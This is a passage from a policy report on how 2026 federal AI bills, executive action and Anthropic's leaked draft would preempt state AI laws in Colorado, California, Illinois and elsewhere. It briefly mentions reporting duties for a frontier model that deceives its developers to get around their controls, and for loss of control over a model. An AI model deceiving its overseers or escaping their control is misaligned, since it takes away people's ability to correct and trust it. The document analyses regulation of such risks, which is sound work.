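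A rule about a finished product can also regulate how it is built. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to look at what a state law does and not only at what it claims to regulate. The precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. Similarly, if a state required chatbots to respond safely to users who mention suicide, and a company could comply only by retraining its model, the law might count as regulating development.

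Bullock therefore thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's 2026 law, Texas's AI law and some of California's rules on automated decisions, as well as the three frontier laws. It might or might not have displaced chatbot laws like Idaho's. Bullock's prediction seems too strong for most of Colorado's law. Employers and banks give notices and human reviews long after the model is trained, so the exemption for later activities should protect those duties. The draft would have been more likely to displace developers' duty to give their customers documentation.

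The FRONTIER Act replaced this clause with the narrower one on catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's summary, it "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", so states lose power only over subjects the federal government would regulate itself. Bullock had called this kind of trade a very reasonable compromise. But Section 9 has no expiry date, whereas the earlier draft would have let states regulate again after three years.

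### Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiations

In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it also passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would preempt some state laws. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.

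Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's leaked bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop because the government would first have to prove the risk to a court, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and defend the decision afterward. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that a weak federal law could use up the political opportunity to pass a stronger one.

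Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language and left out some things it would ultimately like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a company circulating a bill shows Congress what it would settle for. Anthropic did agree to rewrite the preemption language, which it called "not precise enough".

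Senators were also working on a bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports talks between the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from the same month, September, that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Four months earlier, Colorado's legislators had given up their own duty of care, which was about discrimination.

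### What each proposal would do to the state laws

| Proposal | Discrimination laws | Frontier laws | Chatbot laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Stops enforcement | Stops enforcement | Stops enforcement |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Leaves them in force; singles out Colorado's for criticism | Leaves them in force; disclosure duties open to challenge | Leaves them in force; no request to Congress to preempt child safety rules |
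| White House proposal, March 2026 | Depends on what counts as an "undue" burden | Displaces them | Spares child safety rules |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Probably spares duties on deployers; threatens duties on developers | Displaces them for three years | Spares rules on use; threatens rules that require retraining |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Spares them | Displaces duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Spares them |
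| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Unclear until the company rewrites the clause | Displaces at least some duties | Unclear until the company rewrites the clause |

Over about a year, the main target of federal preemption shifted from discrimination laws like Colorado's to catastrophic-risk laws like California's. The White House's December 2025 order targeted Colorado's law by name, while the FRONTIER Act leaves discrimination laws in place and takes over regulation of catastrophic risk. Colorado had meanwhile repealed its law, and Bullock reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had changed how officials in Washington thought about AI risk.

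### State language in the federal bills

Bullock finds that the Great American AI Act copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that, unlike SB 53, the draft did not require the deaths or damage in a catastrophe to come from a single incident. It also did not require developers to report a model that deceived them to get around their controls. The FRONTIER Act restored both provisions, so the federal text moved closer to California's law between June and July.

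The FRONTIER Act also uses California's computing threshold and its figures for casualties and damage. The Act's audit rules resemble those of Illinois, which requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". Both require auditors with "demonstrated competence" and forbid the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other.

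In other places, the FRONTIER Act goes further than any of the three states:

- It counts a developer as large if, over three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. That would catch startups whose revenue is too low for the states' test.
- It makes developers report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody dies or gets hurt. An incident like the Medicare breach might therefore qualify, though the bill does not define "loss of control" either.
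- It lets the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of Colorado's rules on consequential decisions. Federal lawmakers have instead copied from the states' frontier laws, which Congress could adopt as a working package with the support of large developers.

One provision could make California's 10^26 threshold very hard to lower. Federal officials could raise it by regulation but not lower it, even if models below it became dangerous. States could not set their own catastrophic-risk rules for those models, because the preemption clause covers such rules for any AI model. Only Congress could fix this, and it has not yet passed a law on the subject. This would be lock-in in the full sense, much stronger than anything that happened in Colorado.

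### One national rule or many state experiments

The executive order makes the usual argument for a single rule, that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for startups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. This argument is not very convincing for frontier models, because the three state laws share definitions and mostly spare small companies. Chatbot laws differ more from state to state, but most proposals since the moratorium would spare at least those that protect children. Compliance costs alone can't explain that choice, which probably reflects the popularity of child safety laws.

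Bullock makes a better argument for federal action, which is that states lack the capacity to supervise this industry. Illinois's audit law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors. Developers choose and pay the auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding. xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards and license auditors.

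Without a statute, the federal government also improvises. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock objects that officials relied on powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process, but takes no position on whether the decision was wise.

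The case for leaving states free to legislate rests partly on their record. CSIS describes them as laboratories in which the strictest proposals failed and modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. Congress can now copy compromises that have passed in the states, but it has little evidence of how well they work, and preemption could prevent some of that evidence from being gathered. Illinois's audits, for example, start in 2028. If Congress had passed the three-year ban at the end of 2026, it would have lasted until the end of 2029, and nobody would have learned whether the audits worked as Illinois designed them.

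Bullock worries more about preempting future state laws than existing ones. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and they may want stricter ones as models become more capable. A federal law that blocked those could leave the country with rules written for the models of 2026. Bullock concludes that Congress should act but preempt narrowly, one issue at a time. The FRONTIER Act mostly meets that standard, except that officials can raise its threshold but not lower it.

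### What had become law by December 2026

Congress had not enacted any of these proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to House committees on July 23 and lists it as pending. The bill expires when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. The White House proposal never had legal force, and Anthropic was still revising its draft.

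The executive order remained in effect but had not invalidated any state law. The court in xAI's case had not decided whether a state may regulate algorithmic discrimination as Colorado tried to. California could still enforce SB 53. Colorado's replacement law, New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's law were due to take effect on January 1, 2027.
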